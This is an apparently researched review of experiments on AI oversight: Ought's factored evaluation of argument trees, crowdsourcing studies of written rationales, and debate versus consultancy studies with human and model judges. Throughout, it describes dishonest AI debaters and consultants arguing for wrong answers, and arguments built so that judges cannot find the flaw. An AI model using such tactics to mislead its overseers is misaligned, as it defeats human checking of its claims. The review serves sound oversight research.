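| 25th, 50% | 12 | 17 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| 50th, 75% | 6 | 21 | 0.60 | 0.55 |

(The figures for the 25th percentile and a 25% threshold follow from the number of trees whose weakest step scored below 25%: nine false and one true. For the 50% threshold, Ought's precision and recall imply that eight false claims got through, but its error analysis counts nine.)

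Error detection ranges from 36% to 96% depending on the rule for accepting claims, which has nothing to do with the judges. Rejecting every claim would give an accuracy of 0.51. The most natural-looking rule in the table is probably the 25th percentile with a 50% threshold, which accepts half of the true claims and about a third of the false ones. With so few trees, a gap at least that large between true and false claims would occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

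Tuning alone doesn't explain the recall of 0.42 at depth 2, though. The researchers did the same tuning for depth 0, where the judgments contained no useful information. The best rule they found there accepted two of the 25 true claims and none of the 26 false ones, which gives perfect precision but a recall of only 0.08. Recall at depth 2 was much higher, so judges who saw the arguments had very likely noticed something real.

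It's much less clear that splitting the argument helped. At depth 1, where one judge sees the whole argument, the tuned rule accepted nine of 25 true claims and two of 26 false ones. At depth 2, it accepted ten of 24 true claims and one of 25 false ones. Ought says the results don't show whether the two depths differ. Depth 2 even had an advantage, because judges of the root step could read up to 400 characters of subclaims, while judges at depth 1 got 200 characters of quotations. The large improvement came between depth 0 and depth 1, when judges first saw some evidence.

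The subclaims are rationales, so comparing depths 1 and 2 is the experiment's closest test of whether prose helps people who already have quotations. But the two depths also differ in how much of the argument each judge sees, how many quotations the tree contains and how many people judge it. If the subclaims helped and splitting the argument among judges hurt, the two effects could have cancelled out.

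### Lone sceptics

Judges often disagreed widely about the same step. They also tended towards belief, giving most steps an average probability above 50% even when the claim was false. Averaging the judgments would therefore have meant accepting more false claims.

The best-performing rule took the 1st percentile of the judges' answers rather than their average. With seven or eight judges on a step, that is practically the lowest answer anyone gave. In effect, any judge could veto a claim by giving a probability below about 23% on any step. At least one judge did this in almost every false tree, but also in 14 of the 24 true trees. The veto also makes the result depend on how many people judge a tree, since each extra judge is another chance of rejection. The researchers hadn't fixed that number and collected more judgments when they could.

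Pooling judgments didn't stop errors from building up across steps either. The true trees had about 4.2 steps each, and half of them failed at the 25th percentile and a 50% threshold. If steps fail independently, a sound step had roughly a 15% chance of failing even with pooled judgments. At that rate, a sound argument of 20 steps would pass less than 4% of the time. This calculation is rough because the experts had made mistakes that left some of the steps unsound.

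Ought took the disagreement as a sign that the task wasn't clear enough to participants and suggested trying something simpler, such as arguments about arithmetic. But better instructions might not be enough. Bowkis and colleagues warn that even experts disagree on some subtasks, and judging whether a film "takes a progressive stance" could easily be one of them. The error analysis gives this reading some support. The researchers decided afterwards that the truth of the root claim was open to doubt in eight of the 21 trees that the judges got wrong.

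### Why true claims failed

For the error analysis, the researchers used the 25th percentile and the 50% threshold, then read the trees to find out what had gone wrong. Twelve true claims had failed, and the expert's mistakes contributed substantially to eight of those failures. Some experts had written subclaims that were vague or more specific than necessary, and others hadn't given enough evidence.

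In six trees, the evidence was too indirect or ambiguous to fit into a small argument. One review, for example, describes what the film's heroine, Ruth, puts up with: an old racist at the nursing home where she works, a pickup truck belching black smoke in a traffic jam, and a friendly stranger in a bar who gives away the plot of her new book. None of these sentences is praise, but the paragraph as a whole is warm. A reader of the full review would see that the critic liked the film, while a judge who saw only 200 characters of it would not.

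Ought expected larger trees to help in such cases, and they would at least hold more quotations. But if the praise lies in the combined effect of the sentences, someone still has to judge that effect from subclaims rather than from the paragraph.

### Why false claims passed

Nine false claims got through. In eight of them, the judges didn't notice that evidence for some part of a claim was missing. Eight had steps that were too complicated, and seven had both problems. These errors would be hard to fix by adding more judges, because most judges were making the same mistake. For a false claim to pass at the 25th percentile, roughly three-quarters of the judges on every step had to think it more likely true than not.

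The claim about the film banned in China comes from one of these trees. Its subclaims are that the reviewer stresses the film's politics and that the reviewer is excited to see the film spreading. Neither subclaim connects the excitement to the politics, but the judges assumed that the reviewer was excited to see the politics spread. The reviewer was actually pleased that people would see the film's artistic treatment of history.

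The person writing rebuttals could see the gap but had no means of pointing it out, because quoting part of a text can't show that something is missing from the whole. The best available quotation was probably some of the reviewer's praise for the film's art, which wouldn't have contradicted the claim, since a reviewer can be glad about both the art and the politics. The judge needed a sentence in the rebutter's own words, such as "None of these subclaims says that the reviewer was pleased about the politics."

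A judge can check that sentence in a few seconds by rereading the four subclaims, without having to trust the rebutter. The judge couldn't check a sentence like "Nothing in the review says that the reviewer was pleased about the politics" without seeing the review, and would have to take the rebutter's word for it. Such a sentence could still help the judge if the tree's author had a chance to reply. An author who has the review could disprove a false one with a single quotation, so the author's silence would count in the sentence's favour, as a player's silence does in the cat-and-dog game. But in Ought's trees, the author couldn't answer a rebuttal.

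The claim about high-school activists got through for a different reason. The judges hadn't overlooked a gap, because the quotations about "rich kids" and "brats" really did suggest teenagers. Ought describes the problem with probabilities. Let $S$ be the false claim, $q$ the quotation and $t$ the full text of the review. Then

$$\Pr(S \mid q) > 0.6 \quad\text{but}\quad \Pr(S \mid q, t) < 0.1.$$

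The judge's answer fits the evidence shown but is wrong about the review. The context that would correct the judge's impression, such as a mention that one of the activists has graduated from college, may be scattered over 5,000 characters, but a rebuttal could hold only 200. In some trees, a limit of 300 characters would have been enough.

A rebutter allowed to explain could write, "They are in their twenties, and the reviewer calls them kids as an insult." This would fit in the space, but the judge would have to take it on trust because they can't see the text. To address this, Ought proposes treating each rebuttal as a claim, with supporting quotations and a rebuttal of its own. The rebutter could then cite the college graduate as evidence that the group isn't of high-school age. This makes the tree bigger, with more steps at which judges can go wrong.

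Explained rebuttals could also lead judges to reject sound arguments, a risk the error analysis doesn't cover. Anyone can write "None of these subclaims quite says that" about a sound step, because ordinary arguments nearly always leave something unstated. A judge who finds such objections convincing would reject more true claims as well as more false ones. More than half of the true trees already had a judge sceptical enough for the tuned rule to reject them, before anyone had been given a reason to doubt them. To tell whether explained rebuttals help, researchers would have to count both the false claims judges accept and the true claims they reject.

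### How hard the test was

The false arguments may have been fairly easy to recognize. Employees of Ought, who knew the experiment's purpose, wrote both the claims and the trees, and had instructions to choose claims that suited a depth-2 tree. The researchers suggest that untrained people may be worse at supporting false claims than true ones. If so, some judges who seemed to spot a bad inference may have been reacting to clumsy writing instead, and an AI trained to win arguments would write less clumsily.

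The trees were also small, with about four steps and a short distance between the review and the claim, so a dishonest expert had little opportunity to build the obfuscated arguments that Barnes and Christiano described, in which nobody can find the flaw. On the other hand, the judges had no training in spotting gaps and couldn't ask questions, and the ban on explained rebuttals ruled out the most useful reply to several of the false claims. It's hard to say whether a fairer test would have produced better or worse scores.

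The experiment also had two smaller problems. The instructions to judges changed slightly during the experiment. Many participants also judged several steps of the same tree, so they might have carried over what they learned from one step to another. The researchers tried to avoid this when they assigned the work, asked participants whether it had happened, and dropped the affected judgments.

### Explanations without a comparison

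Every judge at every depth had to write an explanation. No group gave only a probability or read what other judges had written, so the experiment can't measure the effect of writing or reading explanations. Having to write one might have made judges more careful or led them to defend a first impression, and either effect would be present in all 2,722 judgments.

The explanations could have been most useful where one judge disagreed with the rest. The tuned rule gave equal weight to a sceptic who had spotted a missing link and one who had misread the question, but reading their explanations might have helped distinguish the two. Researchers could still test this by showing new judges the steps that had a lone sceptic, with half of the judges also seeing the sceptic's explanation. If the explanations help people verify, judges who see them should agree with the sceptic more often than the other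 judges do when the step is flawed, but not when it is sound. They should agree more often in both cases if the explanations are merely persuasive.

Ought published the full dataset, including the explanations, but nobody seems to have published an analysis of them or repeated the experiment with explained rebuttals. Ought (2020) reports that it had finished its factored evaluation experiments by the end of 2019. It then built Elicit, which began as a forecasting tool and became a research assistant. Most of the later entries in Ought's list of its posts are about Elicit.

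Evans (2020) announced the results on the forum LessWrong in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*. Wei Dai, the only commenter, found the results not very conclusive. His questions about whether more were coming and what had happened to the planned follow-ups went unanswered. Nine months later, Ought's *Judgmental forecasting today* (2020) still listed factored evaluation and debate among "yet unproven approaches".

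Ought gave a fuller account in a public question-and-answer session in August 2022. Its staff said that choosing the right task had been about as hard as choosing the right method. When an experiment failed, they couldn't tell whether the method was at fault or whether a simpler task would have tested it more fairly. Looking back, they said their findings "seemed brittle and highly dependent on assumptions about the task". They had come to prefer working on a product, where users' needs determine which tasks matter.

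In 2026, researchers again gave people parts of a larger task, but with different materials. *ART* (2026) is probably the work most similar to the claim trees, since it also checks claims with a tree. Its trees contain written arguments for and against a statement, so they can include the outright objection that support is missing, which Ought's rebutters could not make. But its judges are language models, which score an argument's strength from 0 to 1 under one prompt and pick the stronger of two opposing arguments under another. People never judge the steps, so Ought's question about human judges remains open.

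## What happens when judges must write down their reasons

Ought's judges explained every probability they gave, but only the probabilities counted toward the verdicts. Writing an explanation might make a judge more careful. Another judge who reads it might confirm or overturn the verdict, and an auditor who reads many explanations might discover that the instructions were unclear or that some judges weren't trying. Crowdsourcing researchers have tested some of these possible benefits on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for a few cents each.

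### Having to copy out a quotation

McDonnell, Lease and colleagues (2016), in *Why Is That Relevant?*, asked workers whether web pages were relevant to a search, such as one for dogs to adopt. Some workers only rated each page, on a four-point scale from "definitely not relevant" to "definitely relevant". Others also had to copy two or three sentences from the page to support their rating. Five workers rated each of 700 pages in each condition. The researchers then compared these ratings with official ones from TREC, a US government programme for evaluating search engines.

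Individual workers judged relevance correctly 65% of the time when they didn't have to supply a quotation and 80% of the time when they did. Combining the five ratings for each page raised accuracy to 86% without quotations and 92% with them. These figures don't take into account what the quotations said, so the benefit must have come from requiring workers to supply them. About 54% of the pages were relevant, so workers couldn't have reached 80% just by answering "relevant" more often.

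Requiring a quotation added little time, at least for people who knew the task. Workers who had completed 20 or more tasks took 29 seconds on average with a quotation and 27 without. They were 8% of the workers but supplied about half of the judgments. Newcomers took longer to learn the task when it required a quotation. In an earlier study by other researchers, marking supporting phrases had doubled the time.

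The size of the improvement in accuracy is less clear. Both versions paid five cents, and Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2020) acknowledge in *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing* that some workers may have avoided or abandoned the version that looked slower. The people who stayed could have been more diligent to begin with. The published figures also aren't quite consistent. If single workers are right on 80% of pages and groups of five on 92%, two workers picked at random should disagree on about 18% of pages, but the reported agreement score implies 10% at most. The quotation group did better on every measure, so the effect is probably real, but it may not be 15 points.

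### Explaining in one's own words

McDonnell and colleagues use "rationale" for what is really a piece of evidence, because the worker adds nothing to the page's own words. In *MicroTalk*, Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues (2016) asked workers for reasons in free text. The workers read a sentence and decided whether it showed that a person had lived in a place. Under the task's fussy rules, national officials counted as having lived in their country, but someone who merely worked in a city didn't count as having lived there. For a sentence that mentioned "Bush and his secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice", a good justification for "true" was that a man with a secretary of state must be a national leader. "He was president" was a poor justification because it relies on knowledge from outside the sentence.

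In a study by Drapeau and colleagues, workers who had to justify each answer were right 66% of the time before seeing anyone else's argument, compared with 59% for workers who only answered. The researchers couldn't rule out that the extra work had driven away weaker workers.

A more serious limitation for studying error detection is that the correct answer to every test sentence was "true". The researchers picked the 20 hardest such sentences and used ten of them here, so a worker who always answered "true" would have scored 100%. The seven-point gain could therefore mean that justifying made people apply the rules properly, or only that it made them more willing to accept a claim. The experiment measured $q_1$, the share of right claims accepted, but could not measure $q_0$ because it included no wrong claims.

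In another study, *Revolt*, Chang, Amershi and Kamar (2017) had workers label images and explain their labels when they disagreed with others. According to Kutlu and colleagues, asking for explanations did not improve accuracy unless the workers went on to use them. Kutlu and colleagues suspect that free text is too hard to check, whereas a computer can instantly confirm that a quotation appears on the page.

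### When one answer is easier to justify

The usual explanation for the benefit is accountability, the idea that people take more care when somebody might check their reasons. Kutlu and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis but didn't interview or observe the workers to test it. None of these experiments varied whether anyone would read the reasons, or whether the worker knew what that reader already believed.

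Having to justify a judgment can also distort it, by pushing people towards whichever answer is easier to defend. Workers who had rated a page "not relevant" struggled to support the rating with a quotation, because one sentence can show that a page is relevant but not that the rest of it contains nothing useful. One worker quoted a line advertising Adobe Flash Player, another quoted the fake Latin that web designers use as filler, and some just typed "N/A". Kutlu and colleagues considered asking for quotations only when a worker said "relevant", but feared that workers would then choose "not relevant" to save effort.

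Ought's rebutters, who could only quote, had the same difficulty pointing out a gap. An overseer who must justify every rejection of an AI's claim would have it too. Accepting the claim would be easier, because the AI has already provided quotations that support it. The requirement would therefore lead overseers to accept more of the correct claims but catch fewer of the wrong ones. McDonnell and colleagues didn't report accuracy separately for relevant and non-relevant pages, so we can't tell whether something like this happened in their experiment.

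### Showing the reasons to someone else

McDonnell and colleagues also tried a version in which a second worker saw the page along with the first worker's rating and quotation, and could keep the rating or change it. The first workers were right on 78% of pages. Reviewers corrected 82% of the mistakes and introduced no new ones, which brought the total to 96%. (The paper also gives a figure of 85% for one judge plus one reviewer. That figure treats a page as not relevant whenever the two disagree, and so throws away some of the reviewers' corrections.)

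In one case, the first worker rated a page "definitely not relevant" to a search for dogs to adopt, but quoted a passage inviting readers to give rescue dogs a home. The reviewer saw at once that the rating was a slip. Without the quotation, the reviewer would have had to read the page to find this out.

The result is hard to interpret because reviewers could always read the page. No group of reviewers saw the first rating without the quotation, and all of them had to explain their own decisions in writing. Their success might be due to the quotation, the writing, or simply having a second person check the rating. They took about 26 seconds each, so the quotation doesn't seem to have saved them much time.

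MicroTalk shows the effect of reading someone else's reasons more clearly. After justifying an answer, workers saw an argument for the opposite answer and could change their minds. Accuracy rose from 66% to 71%. The researchers had taken these arguments from the most accurate workers in an earlier run, whom they could identify only because they already knew the right answers.

They then tested whether better-written arguments would work better. Workers changed their answers 20% of the time after reading another worker's argument, and 46% of the time after reading one written by the researchers. About the same proportion of changes went to the correct answer in both groups, so the better writing made people switch more often without making them better at telling when they should. Accuracy was still higher with the researchers' arguments (80% against 71%), though the difference could be due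 to chance.

In the early trials, almost as many workers abandoned a right answer because of a bad argument as corrected a wrong one because of a good argument. Workers were also no more likely to choose correctly when they saw arguments for both sides before answering.

Drapeau and colleagues responded by looking for workers who were harder to fool. They selected people whose own justifications scored high on a readability formula, which estimates the school grade needed to follow a text. These workers reached 78% accuracy after reading a counter-argument. But the researchers chose the filter after looking at the data. When Chen, Bragg and colleagues (2019) tried it in pilot runs of a similar task for *Cicero*, it reduced the number of workers without improving their quality.

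### Talking it over

Chen and colleagues replaced the single counter-argument with a live chat between two workers who disagreed. They used the MicroTalk sentences plus three more, and trained workers beforehand to recognise a good justification. Chatting improved workers' accuracy by 16.7 percentage points on average, while reading one written counter-argument improved it by 6.8. The samples were small, with 38 people chatting and 12 reading. The average chat took each worker 225 seconds, compared with 14 seconds for reading and reconsidering.

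In a second task, based on the word game Codenames, workers had to find the one word in a list that was related to a "positive" clue but to none of the "negative" ones. If the positive clues are "suit" and "tie" and the negative clues are "corporation" and "speed", the answer is "card". "Business" is wrong because it is related to "corporation", and "knot" is wrong because a knot is a unit of speed. Twelve workers' accuracy rose from 66.7% to 98.8% after they discussed the questions with several partners. The task had no comparison group, but a rise that large is hard to attribute to chance.

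In a chat, unlike in a prepared argument, people can ask "How would bridge work?" and get an answer, or challenge the particular mistake their partner has made. Codenames also suits this kind of exchange unusually well because each objection is hard to think of but easy to check, as in Fok and Weld's maze. Almost anyone can see that a knot is a unit of speed once someone has said so.

### What an auditor can find

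Reasons can also expose faults in the task. A reviewer in the dog-adoption search downgraded a page because the rescue organisation was Australian, writing "I suspect Alice was looking for an organization in the US." The task didn't specify where Alice lived, and the rating alone would not have revealed this omission. Chang and colleagues warn that vague guidelines lead honest workers to interpret a task differently, and that employers who screen for "bad" work may then reject these workers. Chen and colleagues found from their chat transcripts that about a sixth of the changes of mind happened because a worker had learned something about the rules.

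In the largest audit, *Crowd vs. Expert*, Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2018) collected about 25,000 ratings with quotations for some 5,000 pages. The combined ratings matched the official ones only 80% of the time, down from 92% in the first experiment. Discarding workers whose quotations differed from everyone else's lowered accuracy, although it had raised accuracy in 2016.

Two of the researchers then examined 200 pages on which the crowd and the official assessor disagreed. They sided with the assessor on 51.5%, attributed 21.5% to a mistake by the assessor, and judged 20% to be reasonable differences of opinion. Counting every departure from the official answer as a worker's error would have been wrong in a large share of these cases. The quotations helped the researchers see what workers had been thinking, but the researchers also read the pages and didn't try the audit without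 quotations, so how much the quotations contributed is a matter of judgement.

### Why an AI that argues to win is different

Workers in MicroTalk and Cicero mostly argued for answers they believed, earned extra pay for good arguments or correct answers, and could see the whole sentence or word list. A debater trained to win has no such incentive to argue for the truth, and a judge in stepwise oversight sees only part of the material. MicroTalk's researchers wrote the arguments in these experiments that were most like a skilled advocate's, and these arguments persuaded people without making them better at judging when to be persuaded.

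Agreement among the judges' reasons would also be weaker evidence that they are right. In the 2016 experiment, workers who quoted the same passage tended to be right, because each had searched the page independently. If an AI gives every judge the same convenient quotation, they may all copy it, and their agreement shows only that they read the same argument. Written reasons can also spread an error. A judge misled by a fluent paragraph may summarise it for a colleague who never saw the original, and the colleague will take the summary for an independent opinion.

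### Passing reasons up the tree

None of these experiments combines written reasons with judging an argument one step at a time. Ought's materials suggest how to do it. Some judges would rate the subclaims, and another judge would see those ratings and decide on the root claim. Researchers would assign people at random to one of three versions:

| Judges of the subclaims | What the judge of the root claim sees |
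|---|---|
| Give a probability only | Probabilities |
| Give a probability and write reasons | Probabilities |
| Give a probability and write reasons | Probabilities and reasons |

The difference between the top two rows is the effect of writing reasons, and the difference between the bottom two is the effect of reading them. Everyone who writes should expect a reader. Otherwise, the bottom two groups would also differ in accountability. The researchers would also have to pay for the extra time and count how many people drop out of each group.

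In Ought's tree about the film banned in China, for example, the judge of the root claim would learn very little from a bare 40% for the subclaim about the reviewer's excitement. The comment "He doesn't say it's because of the politics" would show that judge the missing link, while "It's obviously a political film, so yes" would pass the mistake on to them.

The experiment would need roughly equal numbers of true and false claims, scored separately. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 75% in the share of false claims that judges catch, at the usual significance level, each version would need about 150 false claims, six times as many as Ought's 25. Some of the trees should come from an AI trained to get false claims accepted, because reasons that help judges catch an honest writer's mistakes may not help them against one who is trying to mislead them.

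## Debates about a text the judge cannot read

The workers in MicroTalk and Cicero could read everything they argued about, but someone overseeing a capable AI often can't. Researchers have found an easy way to imitate this situation. They take a multiple-choice question about a long story and keep the right answer and one tempting wrong answer. Two advocates who know the story each argue for one of the answers, and a judge who hasn't read it has to choose between them.

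Most of these experiments use QuALITY, a set of questions about texts of roughly 5,000 words, many of them old science-fiction stories. Most people answer its hard questions incorrectly after 45 seconds with the text, but careful readers answer them correctly. General knowledge helps little because the plots are invented. In 91% of the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, the judge initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%.

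Gullibility doesn't help a judge in this kind of debate, because one of the advocates always argues for the wrong answer. In consultancy, however, a judge who trusts every consultant will answer correctly whenever the consultant is honest, so scores for honest and dishonest consultants have to be kept separate.

### Arguments that added nothing to quotations

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 freelance writers to argue for right and wrong answers in at most 500 characters, with one to three quotations per argument. One question asked what showed the humility of Si Pond, a retired space pilot. The right answer was that he didn't expect anyone in a smart bar to treat him as a celebrity. The wrong answer was his behaviour at a banquet where he received a gold watch. The writer defending it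 quoted a line saying that Pond would have preferred "something a bit more tangible", and argued that he didn't care for symbols of prestige. The quotation is genuine, but it could just as easily be a complaint about the gift.

The judges were 194 workers on Mechanical Turk, who had 90 seconds with the whole story. Some saw only the story, some also saw both sides' quotations, and some saw the quotations and the arguments. Three workers judged each question in each condition. Parrish and her coauthors report accuracy separately for three groups of questions, which differ in how the researchers had picked the wrong answer:

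| How the wrong answer was picked | Story only | With quotations | With quotations and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| It misled hurried readers, and careful readers thought it the best wrong answer | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| It misled hurried readers, but didn't stand out to careful ones | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Careful readers thought it the best wrong answer, but it misled few hurried ones | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |

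Quotations helped in every group, but adding arguments reduced the gain. Quotations may have helped partly by saving time, because clicking on one took the worker to that place in the story. Workers given quotations typically finished in under a minute, so lack of time to read the arguments probably doesn't explain why adding them reduced the gain. In pilot runs, changing the time limit to 60 or 120 seconds made almost no difference.

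The workers did respond to the arguments. Every ten extra words in an argument made them about 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose the answer it supported, although arguments for right answers were not longer than arguments for wrong ones. In a survey of 91 workers, 21 said they had ignored the arguments, either from the start or after finding them misleading, and these 21 did about as well as the workers who had read the arguments.

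Neither advocate had seen the other's argument, so neither could point out its faults. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) therefore added a round of rebuttals in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. They also replaced the crowd with the better 16 of 32 freelancers and gave these judges up to five minutes for each judgment. All the judges saw the story and quotations, and the study compared judgments made with and without the arguments.

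In one debate, the question was what mainly concerned the alien ship in a story. The wrong answer was that the ship wanted to deliver its passengers unharmed to bounty hunters. The debater defending this answer quoted the ship's worry about "a damaged condition" and inferred that its masters were probably bounty hunters. The opposing debater replied that the story never mentions bounty hunters, and quoted a line in which the masters "merely wish to question and examine" the passengers. A judge could read that line at once, but would have to search the whole story to confirm that it never mentions bounty hunters. The debater defending the wrong answer also called the honest argument "deceptive".

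After both rounds, judges who had read the arguments were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%, and otherwise abstained. Judges who had seen only the story and quotations were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5%. When the researchers changed the bonuses so that it paid judges to abstain unless they were at least 75% sure, judges with arguments were right 64.7% of the time and wrong 13.3%, while those without were right 66.7% of the time and wrong 13.7%. None of these differences between judges with and without arguments was statistically significant.

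### Taking the story away

Michael and colleagues showed judges only what the debaters wrote and quoted, not the story itself. Judges could take as long as they liked, ask questions, and request more rounds for a small deduction from their score. Most of the 19 participants were undergraduates on New York University's debate team, and everyone learned the right answer after each debate.

Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. Debates averaged 2.7 rounds and consultancies 4.0. No group judged without an adviser, but the judges' starting beliefs suggest they would have got about half the questions right on their own.

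With consultancy, judges were right 74% of the time overall but only 60% of the time when the consultant was dishonest. If half the consultants were honest, judges must have been right about 88% of the time with them. Debate therefore raised accuracy from 60% to 84% compared with a dishonest consultant, but lowered it by about four points compared with an honest one.

This could still lower overall accuracy if the expert is usually right. Suppose an AI is right on a fraction $p$ of questions and judges treat it as they treated the consultants. Consultancy is then more accurate than debate when

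$$0.88p + 0.60(1-p) > 0.84, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > 0.86.$$

If an AI were right nine times out of ten, judges would make slightly fewer mistakes by talking to it alone than by judging a debate. But they would accept 40% of its wrong answers, compared with 16% in a debate, so debate would be the better choice for an overseer.

The difference between 84% and 74% is only just significant (p = 0.04), and the data are compatible with a benefit of anywhere from almost zero to about 20 percentage points. Michael and colleagues developed the consultancies four months after they began collecting debates, and the mix of participants had changed by then. The difference remained just significant when they allowed for differences between judges (p = 0.0487). The two best judges were right in all 36 debates they judged, and the other judges were right slightly under 80% of the time. Judges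 who were at least 95% confident after a debate were right only 88% of the time.

With GPT-4 in place of the human experts, debate had no advantage over consultancy. Judges were right in 78% of 87 debates and 80% of 76 consultancies. They did better when the AI consultant was dishonest (87%) than when it was honest (74%). GPT-4 lied so clumsily that judges could tell which answer to reject, but when an honest consultant argued weakly, they were left unsure. These judges benefited from explanations that looked bad, as in Jacovi and Goldberg's thought experiment about highlighted punctuation marks.

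### Language models that argue well

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, strengthened the AI's arguments. For each turn, GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 versions, and a model that hadn't seen the story picked the one most likely to persuade a judge. Debates lasted three rounds. Each debater could write up to 150 words per round, and a consultant could write up to 300. Software marked which quotations matched the story exactly.

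The researchers trained 30 human judges and kept 21, choosing them by how well they explained their decisions and agreed with one another. Judging by right answers would have defeated the purpose, since an overseer may not have any. In the main test, these judges made 953 judgments on 47 questions:

| | Human judges | GPT-4 Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
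| Debate | 88% | 76% |

The figure for human accuracy without help comes from a separate set of 24 questions, so the 28-point gain from debate is approximate. The main test also collected many judgments on few questions. But Khan and colleagues had run several smaller trials with different questions, prompts and word limits, and debate beat consultancy in every trial that included both. Human accuracy in debates with GPT-4 models ranged from 86% to 92%.

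GPT-4 Turbo judged more accurately as debaters got better at winning, because the honest side improved more than the dishonest side. With consultants, its accuracy fell as they got better at winning. In debates, human judges also did worse when the debaters were weaker models. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) found a similar benefit from training models to win debates, though again with model judges.

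Pooling six people's judgments on the same question, weighted by confidence, also raised accuracy in debate, from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Voting works only if the judges don't all make the same errors, so most of the errors here weren't shared by every judge. Khan and colleagues couldn't say whether pooling made up for careless judges or for debates in which the honest side had argued badly.

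### When nothing is hidden

Debate may have succeeded only because the judges had so little information. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested this on nine tasks with 128 questions each, using only models as judges. In three tasks, the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't. In the other six, on subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, the judge could see everything the debaters saw, including images in one task. The debaters were Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges were that model and three weaker ones.

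Debate beat consultancy on tasks with a hidden article, text tasks with nothing hidden, and the one task with images. But Kenton and colleagues call consultancy a weak baseline, so they also compared debate with a judge answering the question alone. Debate was clearly better than the judge alone when the article was hidden, except with the weakest judge, Gemma 7B. On the text tasks with nothing hidden, debate helped GPT-3.5 a little, made no significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro, and made Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro worse. On the tasks with an article, every judge did best when it could read the article.

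Kenton and colleagues also tested an AI that argued for the answer it believed, as an ordinary assistant would. On the tasks with a hidden article, that answer was right 88% of the time. Consultancy then gave higher overall accuracy than debate, but judges in debate noticed far more of the AI's mistakes. The human results of Michael and colleagues imply the same trade-off for an AI that is usually right. Kenton and colleagues also found that judges were worse at rejecting a consultant's own mistakes than wrong answers the researchers had assigned, probably because a model makes mistakes on harder questions. The 60% error detection rate in human consultancy may therefore overstate how often people would catch an AI's real mistakes.

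### Why the results changed

It's tempting to treat the sequence from 2022 to 2024 as a failed method that researchers learned to get right. But the studies with human judges compared debate with different things:

| Study | Judge's access to the story | Accuracy with arguments on both sides | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | 90 seconds | 68–72% | The story and the same quotations: 72–74% |
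| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Five minutes | 72% | The story and quotations: 75% |
| Michael and colleagues | Quotations only | 84% | One human adviser: 74% |
| Khan and colleagues | Quotations only | 88% | One AI adviser: 78%; no help: 60% |

The studies by Parrish and colleagues measured what arguments add for someone who already has the story and quotations from both sides. The later two measured what arguments and quotations together add for someone who starts with neither, or how two advocates compare with one. If quotations from both sides were useful and arguments were useless, the results of all four studies would look much the same. The accuracy figures also aren't comparable across rows, because the researchers selected questions differently. Khan and colleagues kept only questions whose answers every careful reader had found unambiguous, while some questions in the two-turn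 study were matters of interpretation, such as a story's mood.

There is only weak evidence for Michael and colleagues' suggestion that longer debates made the difference. Parrish and colleagues found that a second turn didn't help. Khan and colleagues tried one to six rounds with model judges and got the best accuracy after one or two, and Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between one round and three. A subtler version of the argument is that a debater who knows the judge can always ask for another round has less reason to lie in this one. Cutting a model's debate short doesn't test that, because the model hasn't learned from earlier debates what happens to debaters who lie. Nobody has compared short and long debates with human judges while keeping everything else the same.

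Letting the judge ask questions doesn't seem to affect accuracy much. In the human trials of Khan and colleagues, judges who could question the debaters were exactly as accurate as judges who only read the finished debate. This surprised the researchers, since judges can use questions to steer the debate towards whatever is still unclear.

The larger gap in knowledge probably matters more, because a judge who cannot read the story has to learn everything about it from an advocate, while one who can search it for five minutes may need little help. Kenton and colleagues' results fit this, at least for models. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) also fits. In it, three model judges looked for errors in answers with and without the source text. Using more capable judges did not make up for the missing source. Without it, the judges also marked 73–80% of the text of error-free answers as wrong,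 compared with 25–57% when they had it. Debaters can close part of this gap by showing the judge passages from the source.

Verified quotations can't explain the change, since the writers in both studies by Parrish and colleagues also had to copy their quotations from the story. But verified quotations matter more when the judge can't read the story. Khan and colleagues point out that without them, a dishonest debater could invent another plot.

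Better judges and advocates are harder to rule out. The two-turn study selected its judges for accuracy and still found no benefit, so selection alone isn't enough. But it didn't give them experience questioning skilled opponents, as Michael and colleagues did. Advocates in the one-turn study had about an hour to read a story and write some 14 arguments, or roughly four minutes per argument, including the reading. Four researchers later rated a sample of these arguments and their rebuttals above seven out of ten on average, so the writing wasn't obviously poor. But advocates working that quickly may have missed the passage that would settle a question.

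### How much of the gain comes from argument

Khan and colleagues ran the only direct test of whether written arguments help a judge who cannot read the story, using GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. The debaters could use quotations alone, arguments alone, or both. The judge was most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone. Adding arguments to quotations lowered accuracy because the arguments helped the dishonest side more than the honest one. The same happened in consultancy. The researchers still kept the arguments for their human trials because they thought people would find them more natural to read.

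Human judges may also rely on quotations. Of the 16 judges who answered a survey, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations to decide. In debates, the most common cause of human judges' errors was the honest debater's poor choice of quotations, which contributed to 67% of errors. In consultancies, 74% of errors involved a judge who couldn't get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Michael and colleagues also found that these were the most common problems in debates and consultancies, at 46% and 52% respectively.

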